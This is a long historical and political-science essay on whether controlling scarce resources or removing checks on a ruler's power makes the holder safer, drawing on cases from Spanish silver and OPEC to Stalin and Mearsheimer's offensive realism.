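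Rubber trees take about six years to start yielding rubber, so the high prices of 1925 led to new supplies long after prices had fallen. British growers had a few very good years and then faced stronger competitors. In 1934 Britain brought the Dutch into a new agreement that covered nearly all rubber exports. This worked better because few rivals remained outside it to increase their output. The agreement collapsed in practice when Japan conquered the rubber-growing region in 1942, and the United States then built a large synthetic rubber industry within about two years.

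The oil exporters followed a similar course on a much larger scale. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States over its support for Israel. By January 1974 the Gulf members of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, had raised the price from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. The Iranian revolution then helped push it above $30 by 1980. The exporters' income rose sharply, as the low short-run elasticities suggest.

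Over the next few years, though, drivers bought more efficient cars, power companies switched to coal, gas and nuclear energy, and oil companies opened fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. World oil use fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983. OPEC's share of production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985. Saudi Arabia tried to hold the price up by cutting its own output from about ten million barrels a day to less than three million, while other OPEC members sold more than they had agreed to. Late in 1985 Saudi Arabia increased production again. The price fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10 by the middle of 1986, and Saudi oil revenue that year was roughly four-fifths lower than in 1981.

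Even so, the Saudi monarchy survived, and the average price in 1986 was still higher after inflation than before October 1973. The exporters had lost much of their power over the market, but most were better off than if they had never used it. They would probably have done better still if they had raised prices more slowly.

### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in small quantities in magnets, lasers and many electronic devices. China mined about 97% of the world's supply in 2010, when it cut its export quota by around 40%. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. The Chinese government denied imposing a ban, and researchers who have examined trade records disagree about how much shipments changed.

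Some rare-earth prices rose more than tenfold by mid-2011. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian mining company, and an American firm reopened a mine at Mountain Pass in California. Manufacturers also found ways to use less of the metals. But prices had fallen sharply by 2012, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt in 2015. China dropped its quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

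China's share of rare-earth mining fell to around 60% by the end of the decade, but it still refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Fifteen years of efforts to reduce dependence on China have therefore achieved much less than the nitrate and oil cases would suggest. One reason may be that rare earths were expensive only briefly. Investors hesitate to build refineries that China can make unprofitable by selling cheaply, so even in the long run, rivals may expand supply less in response to high prices than the technology would allow.

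China tried again in 2025, with more success. In April, after President Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and in October it announced much broader controls. Within weeks Trump and President Xi agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. In November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It similarly extended its suspension of a ban on exporting several other minerals, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

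| Control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, though licences are still necessary and sales for US military use are still illegal |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, on processing technology and on some foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

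China could withhold rare earths without losing much income because they are a tiny part of its exports, whereas cotton was the Confederacy's main source of foreign income. Licences also let China keep selling to most customers while it threatened a few. But its threats have given those customers more reason to leave. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the company that now runs Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects the mine from the low prices that ruined its previous owner. China has gained from its controls so far, but it will take years to learn whether it loses the market because of them.

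### When the holder depends on the income

Spain's American silver is the classic example of the other danger. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, calculate that the silver provided 29% of the Castilian crown's revenue at its peak in 1587–89. That is a larger share than Norway's government got from oil and gas in the early 2000s.

They argue that silver did most of its political damage by making it easier for the crown to borrow. A Castilian king who wanted new taxes needed the consent of the Cortes, an assembly in which the main cities had votes, and he would normally have had to accept limits on his power in return. He needed nobody's consent to collect the crown's share of the silver, and bankers were willing to lend against it. Philip II could therefore borrow, start a war and go to the Cortes only when he couldn't repay his loans.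 After his default in 1575, the Cortes resisted for a long time before doubling the main sales tax, and it got very little in return. By then the army was already in the field, and refusing would have endangered it.

The timing of Spain's institutional decline is open to dispute. After the Armada's defeat in 1588, the Cortes attached conditions to a new tax, at least on paper. Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022), in *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, agree that silver weakened Spain's institutions but date the decline later, noting that Iberian parliaments met about as often as England's until the seventeenth century. Drelichman (2005), in *All that glitters*, partly blames the privileges of Spain's social elite, which silver did not create.

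Silver also raised prices in Spain, which made Spanish goods harder to sell abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effects of natural gas on the Netherlands in the 1970s. To estimate silver's overall effect, Charotti and colleagues compared Spain with a weighted average of England, Sweden, Italy and France, with the weights chosen to match Spain's record before 1500. Spain's income per person was about 40% higher than this average by 1600, but 40% lower by 1750.

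England makes up 73% of this artificial Spain, and its economy grew unusually fast after 1650, so some of the later gap probably reflects English success rather than Spanish failure. Without England, the result for Spain's total output no longer holds. The paper also compares Spain with a country that received American silver later, through trade, so it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had found any. But Abad and Palma find in *The Fruits of El Dorado* that England and the Netherlands gained most in Europe from American metals, while Spain and Portugal failed to profit. This fits the view that earning silver through trade was better than owning the mines.

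Spain's people probably lost in the long run, but the Habsburg kings did better. Silver helped pay for a century of wars and let them keep seeking dominance in Europe after a poorer king would have had to stop. They kept the throne until their line died out in 1700.

Economists disagree about whether natural resources harm countries in general. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner compared 87 countries and found that those relying more on exports of raw materials grew more slowly between 1965 and 1990. Drelichman and Voth report that when Mehlum, Moene and Torvik later divided the same countries by the quality of their institutions, the link disappeared among those with better institutions, such as Norway. The measure of dependence is also questionable, because a country whose other industries do badly for unrelated reasons will appear to depend heavily on its resources.

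The political evidence is also mixed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Michael Ross argues that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income away from foreign companies. If he is right, oil can harm a country while making its ruler safer, so the resource curse gives an autocrat little reason to want less oil. Some writers fear that advanced AI would likewise free rulers from depending on their people.

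### Japan's search for oil

*Japan Prepares for Total War* (Michael Barnhart, 1987) describes Japan's attempt to secure its supplies by conquest, though Japan never dominated a resource. After the First World War, a group of Japanese officers concluded that Germany had lost partly because the blockade had cut off its supplies. Japan had even fewer raw materials, so the officers wanted an empire that could provide them. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and by 1937 Japan was fighting a full-scale war in China. That war used more fuel, steel and machinery than the conquests supplied, so Japan became more dependent on imports, especially from the United States, which sold it about 80% of its oil.

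In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies did the same. Japan had enough oil stored for perhaps two years. The American government wanted Japan to withdraw from China, but the Japanese army refused. The chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, compared his country to a patient who would probably die without a dangerous operation. In December Japan attacked the United States and Britain, and soon captured the oilfields of the East Indies.

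Given Nagano's view of the alternative, accepting bad odds made some sense. But withdrawing from China would have ended the empire there while leaving the home islands in little danger. Japan's leaders treated the survival of the empire as if it were the survival of the nation. Their earlier conquests had also led to this position by provoking the embargo.

American submarines sank so many tankers that hardly any oil reached Japan by 1945. About three million Japanese people had died, and the country lost its empire and spent almost seven years under occupation. Japan then bought its oil on the world market, and by the late 1960s it had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world. The comparison is a little unfair to the leaders of the 1930s, who faced high tariffs and closed colonial markets, while their successors had American protection and access to American customers. But an unconquered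 Japan under embargo would still have been much better off than Japan was in 1945. This is the clearest case in this section of a state that ruined itself by seeking more security than it had.

### De Beers and Standard Oil

Some holders of scarce resources prospered for decades. Cecil Rhodes founded the diamond company De Beers in 1888, and for most of the twentieth century it sold at least 80% of the world's rough diamonds. It bought the output of potential rivals, including the Soviet Union, and stored stones when demand was weak. Its advertising persuaded people that an engagement required a diamond and that nobody should resell one. In the elasticity formula, these practices reduced rivals' ability to respond and buyers' willingness to switch.

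De Beers could also punish producers who left. When Zaire began selling its own diamonds in 1981, the price of stones like Zaire's fell sharply, reportedly because De Beers had released similar ones from its stock. Zaire returned two years later. The arrangement broke down gradually after 1990, as Russian, Australian and Canadian producers sold more diamonds independently, and in 2000 the company stopped trying to control world supply. Its share has since fallen below 40%, and laboratory-grown diamonds have cut its value. But the Oppenheimer family, who had controlled De Beers for most of its history, agreed in 2011 to sell their stake for $5.1 billion, before these substitutes could harm them.

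John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil by 1880. It cut costs and got secret discounts from railways. The price of kerosene fell sharply while it dominated the market, which gave customers little reason to look for alternatives. But its treatment of competitors made it many political enemies, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. New oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had already reduced its share to about 65%.

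Rockefeller had stopped running the company years earlier, but he was still its largest shareholder, with about a quarter of the stock, and he received shares in all its successors. Those shares rose quickly, partly because investors could now see what the separate businesses were worth and partly because more people were buying cars. Ron Chernow estimates in his biography *Titan* (1998) that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913, even though the company had lost its dominance. He could safely lose control because the courts that broke up his company also protected his property. A dictator who loses power usually has no such protection.

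## Rulers who remove the checks on their power

The complaint that a ruler cannot safely give up power is at least as old as *Hiero*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Xenophon imagines the tyrant of Syracuse telling the poet Simonides how miserable his life is. Hiero fears both crowds and being alone. He dares not go without guards, but he fears them too. He gets rid of brave and capable citizens because they might overthrow him, and then has to rely on worse ones. He cannot retire, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. He concludes that nobody would gain more from hanging himself than a tyrant.

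Simonides advises Hiero to spend his money on the city and have his mercenaries protect the citizens too, so that the citizens will want to keep him alive. He doesn't suggest that Hiero accept any legal limits. Some readers, including the philosopher Leo Strauss, have suspected Hiero of exaggerating to discourage a clever visitor who might want his position. The real Hiero died in office in 467 BC, apparently of natural causes. The Syracusans drove out his brother and successor within about a year, but the historian Diodorus says the brother lived out his life as a private citizen in southern Italy.

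Modern scholars have developed Hiero's complaints into more precise arguments that nobody can rely on an unchecked ruler's promises, nobody tells him the truth, and losing office would be disastrous for him. These arguments treat the ruler himself, rather than his regime, as the holder of power.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Most dictators can't rule alone, so they promise their supporters money, jobs or influence. According to Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), a central idea of recent research is that rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle. But if no court or assembly can make a ruler keep his promises, his supporters' only remedy is to overthrow him.

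Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model this choice. Suppose the ruler pays each ally *b*, a challenger offers *t*, and the ruler will inflict a punishment worth *r* on anyone who joins a failed rebellion. The rebellion succeeds if more than a fraction *p* of the allies join. Each ally has only a rough idea of the challenger's offer and cannot be sure what the others will do. In this kind of model, an ally who is just undecided regards every level of participation as equally likely, so he puts the chance of failure at *p*. Staying loyal is then worth *p*·*b* to him, and rebelling is worth *t* − *p*·*r*. He rebels if

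*t* > *p*·(*b* + *r*).

If *p* is 0.6, *b* is 10 and *r* is 20, a challenger has to offer more than 18. If the ruler stops paying his allies, the challenger only has to offer more than 12. The ruler could raise that threshold back to 18 without paying anyone by increasing the punishment from 20 to 30. Terror can therefore replace kept promises, at least in the model, and a ruler with enough power of his own doesn't need the allies.

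Secrecy makes the problem worse. When the allies receive nothing, they may not know whether the ruler is cheating them or the treasury is empty, so they may rebel against a ruler who has kept his word. Boix and Svolik argue that a legislature or ruling council helps the ruler by letting his allies see what there is to share. In their data on dictatorships since 1950, rulers with legislatures stayed in office for an average of 8.47 years, compared with 6.06 years for those without. After allowing for other differences, they estimate that a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth.

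That estimate probably exaggerates the effect, because a legislature is more likely to exist where the ruler and his allies already have a workable balance of power. Boix and Svolik themselves argue that a ruler will ignore the legislature once his allies are too weak to rebel. They found that a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one each year if his country's exports were diverse, but only 1 in 28 if it exported a single product. Dictators who can fund their rule from one export seem to need fewer allies.

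Mexico is one of the better examples of limits on power protecting rulers. Its revolutionary generals fought repeatedly over the presidency until an assassin killed the president-elect, Álvaro Obregón, in 1928. Plutarco Elías Calles then persuaded the main factions to join a single party. About a quarter of the army revolted in 1929, and after that revolt failed there were no more. From 1934 each president had great power for six years, then handed over to a successor and could retire. The party governed until 2000.

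### English borrowing after 1688

Lenders have the same difficulty as allies. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payments to many of his bankers, who could do little about it. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 made the crown more powerful by limiting it. After James II fled, William III and Mary II accepted that they could not raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament. Many of the government's lenders had seats or allies in Parliament, so the king could no longer default on them by himself. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and William used the borrowed money to fight Louis XIV of France.

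Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) challenged this account in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*. Interest rates remained high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, although they should have fallen soon afterwards if it had convinced lenders that the government would repay them. Wars and political instability were partly responsible, and the rates tended to move with Dutch rates. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

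These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the new constitution quickly reassured lenders, but they don't rule out a benefit. The government was borrowing unusually large sums for a war, which would normally raise interest rates, and lenders had to consider that James might return with French help and repudiate William's debts. The government still gained from being able to borrow so much more, even at a high rate.

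Higher taxes may explain the borrowing better than trust in the constitution does. Tax revenue roughly doubled between the 1680s and the 1690s, which gave lenders better security whatever they thought of Parliament. But Parliament had refused money to earlier kings partly because it didn't trust them, so the higher taxes may have resulted from the new limits on royal power.

The British state gained more than its monarchs did. Parliament forced William to disband most of his army after the war, and his successors gradually lost control of policy, but they kept the throne. In France, Louis XVI paid roughly twice Britain's interest rate in the 1780s. His debts forced him to summon the Estates-General in 1789, and the revolutionaries executed him in 1793. But Louis's power was also limited. French law courts had repeatedly obstructed his tax reforms, and these limits did not bring him cheap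 credit.

### What people hide from a ruler

Xenophon's Hiero also says that he cannot enjoy praise, because people who dare not criticise him may be flattering him. Ronald Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a ruler frightens people, the less he knows about what they really think of him. Wintrobe expects rulers to respond by buying loyalty as well as using force, for example by paying important supporters more than they could earn elsewhere. But a ruler cannot easily tell whether the people he overpays are loyal.

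The economist Timur Kuran showed in *Now Out of Never* (1991) how hidden opposition could bring down a government that seemed secure. Suppose ten people all privately dislike the government. The first will protest whatever the others do. The second and third will join once two people are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for eight. The tenth is too frightened ever to join. Only the first person protests, because nobody else will join until at least two people are protesting, and so the government looks safe.

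Now suppose the second person becomes slightly braver and willing to join a single protester. Two protesters are enough to bring in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Even a very good secret police force would have had trouble predicting this, because nobody had behaved differently the day before.

Romania's Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader in November 1989. On 21 December, part of the crowd jeered at a rally he had called in Bucharest, and four days later a firing squad shot him. Yet he had ruled for 24 years by then. Fear usually protects a ruler, since people who would like to rebel cannot find each other. In Timur Kuran's example of a society of ten people, all ten opposed the government, but it was safe until one of them became slightly more willing to protest.

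Subordinates also hide bad news, though this can hurt the country far more than the ruler. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from villages that had none to spare. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. Mao left more of the daily government to others for a few years but remained the country's dominant leader until he died. Stalin came closer to ruin through bad information. He ignored repeated warnings that Germany would attack in June 1941, and his intelligence chiefs had good reason to tell him what he wanted to hear.

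### Why rulers don't step down

The danger of losing office depends heavily on how a ruler loses it. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, including what happened to each within a year of leaving. Only 8% of those who left under their country's normal rules suffered exile, prison or death. Among those who lost office through a coup, revolt or other irregular means, 80% did. About 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison, and 18% were killed by their enemies.

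A ruler who abolishes elections may keep his office longer, but he also removes the safest way of leaving it. He then has a reason to gather more power even if he would rather retire.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, compared different kinds of dictatorship, using 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They call a regime personalist if one man controls policy and appointments without a ruling party or group of officers able to restrain him. In such regimes 69% of leaders suffered exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. The difference remained when the leader and his regime fell together:

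| Kind of regime | Leaders who escaped punishment when another dictatorship followed | Leaders who escaped punishment when democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

Geddes and colleagues suggest that a party or professional army can survive a change of regime and enforce a promise of immunity, but a personalist ruler usually leaves behind no institution strong enough to protect him. He therefore has little reason to negotiate. Force played a part in ending more than 80% of personalist regimes.

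A ruler might accept a higher chance of punishment after losing office if he became much less likely to lose it. Suppose a party leader has a 10% chance of losing office each year and a 37% chance of being punished if he does. His yearly risk of punishment is 3.7%. If he removes the party's checks and the chance of punishment after losing office rises to 69%, he is safer only if his yearly chance of losing office falls by almost half, to below about 5.4%.

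Personalist rulers don't seem to have made themselves more secure in office by escaping control. Monarchs lost office at a rate of about 5% a year, and party leaders only a little more often. Half of all personalist and military regimes, taken together, fell within eight years, which implies a yearly risk of about 8%, and personalist rulers usually fell with their regimes. Military rulers had more to gain from escaping control, because their fellow officers removed them so often that they lost office at a rate of 16% to 20% a year.

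This fits the later finding by Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, that concentrating power in one man made military-led regimes last longer and party-led regimes end sooner. Whether removing checks protects a ruler may therefore depend on how well those checks were working for him.

Attempts to hold on to power can also bring a ruler down. In 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, was purging his inner circle when part of his army mutinied. According to Goemans, the surviving mutineers fled to Tanzania and Amin sent troops after them. Tanzania fought back and overthrew him the next year. But Amin escaped, and Krcmaric notes that he lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, refused several offers of sanctuary and fought until rebels killed him. Some commentators have blamed his refusal on the threat of international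 prosecution, which may have made exile look less safe than it had in Amin's day.

Debs and Goemans argue more generally in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office would harm them less. A ruler may also overestimate the danger of leaving. According to Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016), 23% of African rulers deposed since the end of the Cold War went into exile, around 8% went to prison, and 5% died violently. Those risks are high by the standards of an elected politician, but most of these rulers avoided exile, prison and violent death.

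### Kings, emperors and their heirs

The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. His university, Cambridge, reports that 22% died in accidents, battles or killings, including 15% who were murdered. This comes to about one murder for every hundred years of rule, or 1,000 per 100,000 rulers a year. Historians' estimates of the murder rate in medieval European towns are mostly in the tens per 100,000 people a year. Other nobles would make a fairer comparison, since many of them died violently too.

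Eisner's figures show that being king was dangerous, but they don't compare kings with more checks on their power to kings with fewer. The murder rate of kings fell between the early Middle Ages and the end of the eighteenth century, although many kings became much more powerful over their nobles during that time. That counts somewhat against the idea that concentrating power put kings in danger.

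Much of the danger came from the succession. *Killing Kings* (Melisende's Library, 2017), a summary of Eisner's work, puts murder to gain the throne first among the common scenarios, ahead of murder by neighbouring rulers. A king who names an heir gives someone a reason to want him dead. If he names no heir, his supporters may start fighting over the succession before he dies.

In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that kings were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited automatically. An eldest son is usually young enough to wait for the throne, and everyone knows whom to support when the king dies. The rule stops the king from choosing his heir but probably makes him safer. Some of the difference may have arisen because stable kingdoms found it easier to adopt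 the rule.

Rome never had a reliable rule of succession. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, studied the 69 rulers of the unified empire from Augustus to Theodosius using survival analysis, the method Scheffer and colleagues used on states. Marginal Revolution's *How long does a Roman emperor last for?* (2023) reports that 62% of them died violently. According to Courthouse News, the risk was greatest in an emperor's first year, fell over the next seven, and rose again after about twelve years.

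The 62% figure weights every emperor equally, so one who lasted three months counts as much as Augustus, who ruled for four decades. Many of the short reigns came in the third century, when armies kept proclaiming new emperors. Still, the early peak suggests that emperors were in more danger just after taking power than later in their reigns. They had also removed most of the Senate's control over them, but they still depended on soldiers, who could replace them much faster than the Senate could.

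Augustus knew the danger of looking too powerful. His adoptive father, Julius Caesar, became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and senators stabbed him to death within weeks. Augustus formally restored the republic in 27 BC and let the Senate keep its honours and some provinces, but he kept most of the army. He died in bed at 75. It is hard to say how much his show of restraint helped, because his rivals were also dead or exhausted after years of civil war.

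### Danger before power, and power before danger

Caesar's enemies wanted to destroy him before he became dictator, so his case is a poor test of whether dictatorship endangered him. The modern data have the same problem. Rulers often remove checks because they expect a coup, just as some states arm because they feel threatened. A coup that follows might therefore have happened even if the checks had stayed in place.

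The bias can also run the other way. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga studied military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. Koga argues that a successful or failed coup leaves the elite temporarily unable to organise against the ruler, and that rulers use this time to consolidate power. A ruler who waits for such a moment will look safer after a purge partly because his opponents were already weak. Because the two biases have opposite effects, the raw difference between personalist and other rulers does not measure how much danger a ruler creates by removing checks.

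In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik describes how seizing more power endangers a ruler but may make him safer if he succeeds. About two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders removed more than two-thirds of those. A ruler who tries to escape his allies' control gives them a reason to remove him while they still can. If he succeeds, they become too weak to threaten him, much as the overwhelmingly strong player rules alone in the coalition model. He still needs people to carry out his orders, unless AI can replace them.

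Stalin is the clearest example of a ruler who removed the checks on his power. In mid-1924, after Lenin's death, the Politburo that ran the Soviet Communist Party had seven full members, including Stalin. He later had four of the others executed, his agent murdered Trotsky, and Mikhail Tomsky shot himself to avoid arrest. Stalin died of a stroke in 1953. He lay for hours without a doctor because his guards were too frightened to enter his room, but at 74 he would probably have died anyway.

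Stalin's six colleagues died because he wanted more power, not because they had too little. All seven men might have lived longer under an arrangement that stopped any of them from killing the rest. But once one of them was willing to kill, the most powerful man was clearly safer than the others.

Mao also died naturally in office, in 1976, as did Francisco Franco in Spain and Kim Il Sung in North Korea. Such deaths are not rare. Goemans counts 126 leaders who died of natural causes while in power, compared with roughly 90 whose enemies killed them during or soon after an irregular removal. His figures include democratic leaders, so they don't show how likely a dictator is to die either way. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and most of their regimes survived them.

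But a ruler deciding whether to seize complete power should not count on resembling Stalin or Mao. The median dictator in Svolik's data lasted only about three and a half years. The rulers who died peacefully after decades in power had survived the period when most others fell, and they may have been unusually capable, ruthless or lucky from the start. The base rates suggest that trying to seize complete power is dangerous and that rulers who succeed are often fairly safe. They don't show that complete power made those rulers any safer than they would have been leading a party that let its former leaders retire.

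The Soviet Communist Party later became closer to that kind of party. Stalin's successors had Lavrentiy Beria, his former police chief, shot in 1953, but after that they mostly let the losers of power struggles live. When Vyacheslav Molotov and Georgy Malenkov failed to remove Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and put Malenkov in charge of a power station. Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out in 1964 and gave him a pension. He died of heart disease seven years later.

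## The case that more power is always safer

Some theorists think that great powers always face the same danger as Stalin's colleagues, a rival who will not stop at a moderate amount of power. They also think that a state's best protection is to be stronger than all its neighbours. The best-known version is offensive realism, which the American political scientist John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001).

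### From uncertainty to dominance

Mearsheimer makes five assumptions: states have no authority above them to protect them, every great power has some ability to attack the others, no state can be certain what another intends, survival is each state's main goal, and states choose rationally how to pursue it. Glenn Snyder writes in *Mearsheimer's World* (2002) that Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with this list.

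Mearsheimer derives aggression from fear rather than including it among his five assumptions. A friendly neighbour may have a hostile government in ten years, and it will still have an army. If it attacks, its victim cannot rely on anyone for rescue. A state can't control what its neighbours will want in the future, but it can try to keep them too weak to act on it. Every shift of power in its favour therefore makes it safer.

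Mearsheimer thinks it is especially hard for a state to estimate what Waltz called an appropriate amount of power when the dangers are decades away. A state should therefore keep gaining power until its region has no other great power. Gowan summarises the theory in *A Calculus of Power*: a great power that fails to pursue hegemony will eventually put its survival at risk. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, distinguishes maximisers, who struggle on until they achieve something like hegemony, from satisficers, who stop when they feel reasonably secure.

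Mearsheimer thinks no state can realistically dominate the whole world, because armies have great difficulty crossing oceans to attack a defended coast. The exception would be a state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation. Otherwise, the best a state can do is dominate its own region and stop other states from dominating theirs. He considers the United States the only modern state to have managed this. Layne objects that if oceans stop the United States from conquering other regions, they should also protect it from whoever dominates those regions.

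Mearsheimer expects states to expand only when the benefits exceed the costs and risks, and to wait when a stronger opponent blocks them. In 1990 he even wrote that the costs of expansion "usually outrun the benefits before domination is achieved", which is close to what defensive realists believe. But he has kept the main claim. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) surveys great-power competition since 1800, and the magazine India's World quotes his conclusion that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

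### How good were the gambles?

Mearsheimer denies that aggression usually fails. He cites a count of wars between 1815 and 1980 in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63, or 62%. That is good evidence against the claim that starting a war never benefits the attacker. But governments mostly start wars they expect to win, often against much weaker opponents, so the count is a poor guide to how often attempts to dominate a region succeed.

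He finds only five such attempts in the last two centuries or so, by the United States, Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Japan and Nazi Germany. Only the American one succeeded, and he admits that one in five is not an impressive rate. But he argues that three of the four failures came close to succeeding. Napoleon, the Kaiser and Hitler all won major victories and conquered large areas, and he sees their attempts as calculated risks, since they had reason to hope that their enemies would not combine in time.

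A reasonable bet can lose, so the outcomes alone don't show that these leaders were foolish. We also need to know their odds and what would have happened if they had not sought dominance. In the invented example from the first section, a holder's chance of survival is 0.98 if it reaches dominance and 0.60 if it tries and fails. If it has a one-in-five chance of success, its overall chance of surviving the attempt is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 0.68. The gamble makes sense only if the holder's chance of survival would be lower without it.

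Five cases are too few to establish the odds, and the American attempt was much easier than the others. Still, Germany in 1914 seems unlikely to have faced a one-in-three chance of destruction if it kept the peace. Even if Russia had become too strong to defeat by about 1917, as German generals feared, it would still have had to decide to attack and then beat one of the best armies in the world. Japan in 1941 fits Mearsheimer's description better, because it had already put itself in a position where its leaders saw no safe choice.

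### What the defensive realists reply

Glenn Snyder is puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer reach such different conclusions from nearly the same assumptions. He thinks Mearsheimer also assumes, without saying so, that great powers value security far more highly than Waltz supposes. In Waltz's theory, states stop seeking more safety when it is no longer worth what they would have to give up for it. Mearsheimer's states don't reach that point, because a state with a marked advantage can take more from its rivals and give up less to do so.

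Conquest may well get easier as a state grows, since a conqueror that has absorbed three neighbours has more soldiers for the fourth. But easier conquest makes the state safer only if conquering makes it safer, and the remaining rivals may respond in ways that prevent that. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, points out that this school of realism bases its claim to be scientific partly on parallels with economics, so failing to take economics seriously would be a damaging fault. Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, and a firm that kept expanding after its costs had overtaken its revenue would eventually go bankrupt.

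Charles Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95) that uncertainty about intentions doesn't favour competition as much as Mearsheimer thinks. A rational state should compare the risk of holding back when its neighbour is aggressive with the risk of arming and frightening a neighbour that only wanted to be safe.

Suppose a state has a 0.90 chance of survival if it arms heavily, whatever its neighbour wants. If it holds back, its chance is 0.98 beside a neighbour that wants only safety and 0.70 beside one that wants conquest. Holding back is then safer if the chance that the neighbour wants conquest is below about 29%.

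Mearsheimer could reply that the neighbour may change. If a peaceful neighbour has a 2% chance of becoming aggressive each year and never changes back, the chance that it has done so within twenty years is about 33%. If it has, the state would be safer having armed. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the state would notice the change and could arm in time. It has longer to react when conquest is hard. Van Evera argues that easy conquest also tempts aggressors, and that they are more likely to hold back when they fear that victory would be impossible or bring heavy losses.

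Glaser also thinks states can learn about each other's intentions. Limits on offensive weapons would make a war of conquest harder to fight, so a government that accepts them gives some evidence that it isn't planning one. A state can judge from such evidence that arming is the bigger risk, even though Mearsheimer is right that the evidence can never make it certain.

If too much expansion is dangerous, defensive realists need to explain why so many states have attempted it. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), which examined Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, Jack Snyder argued that groups that each want a limited kind of expansion support one another's plans, and together produce more expansion than any of them would have chosen. In Germany, industrialists and naval officers got a fleet, which antagonised Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs, which antagonised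 Russia. Each group got something valuable, but the whole country had to face both enemies.

Jack Snyder thinks such coalitions then justify their policies with strategic myths, such as that attack is easier than defence, that threats will make rivals give in, or that losing one distant possession will lead to the loss of the rest. Leaders may come to believe even myths that began as propaganda. Snyder found the problem worst where a few concentrated interests shared power, as in imperial Germany and Japan. Democratic voters, who would have to pay for expansion, were better able to stop it.

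The two schools disagree about several well-known episodes:

| Episode | Offensive realist reading | Defensive realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's restraint from 1871 to about 1900 | Germany would have lost the great-power war that further expansion would have caused, so it waited. | Germany had enough power, and Bismarck wanted to keep what it had. |
| The coalition against Germany before 1914 | Germany's growing strength alarmed its neighbours, and milder behaviour would have made little difference. | Germany's fleet, tariffs and diplomatic crises turned possible neutrals into enemies. |
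| Japan's attack in 1941 | War was a reasonable gamble once the embargo had begun. | The army and navy had pursued expansion for their own purposes and created the danger themselves. |
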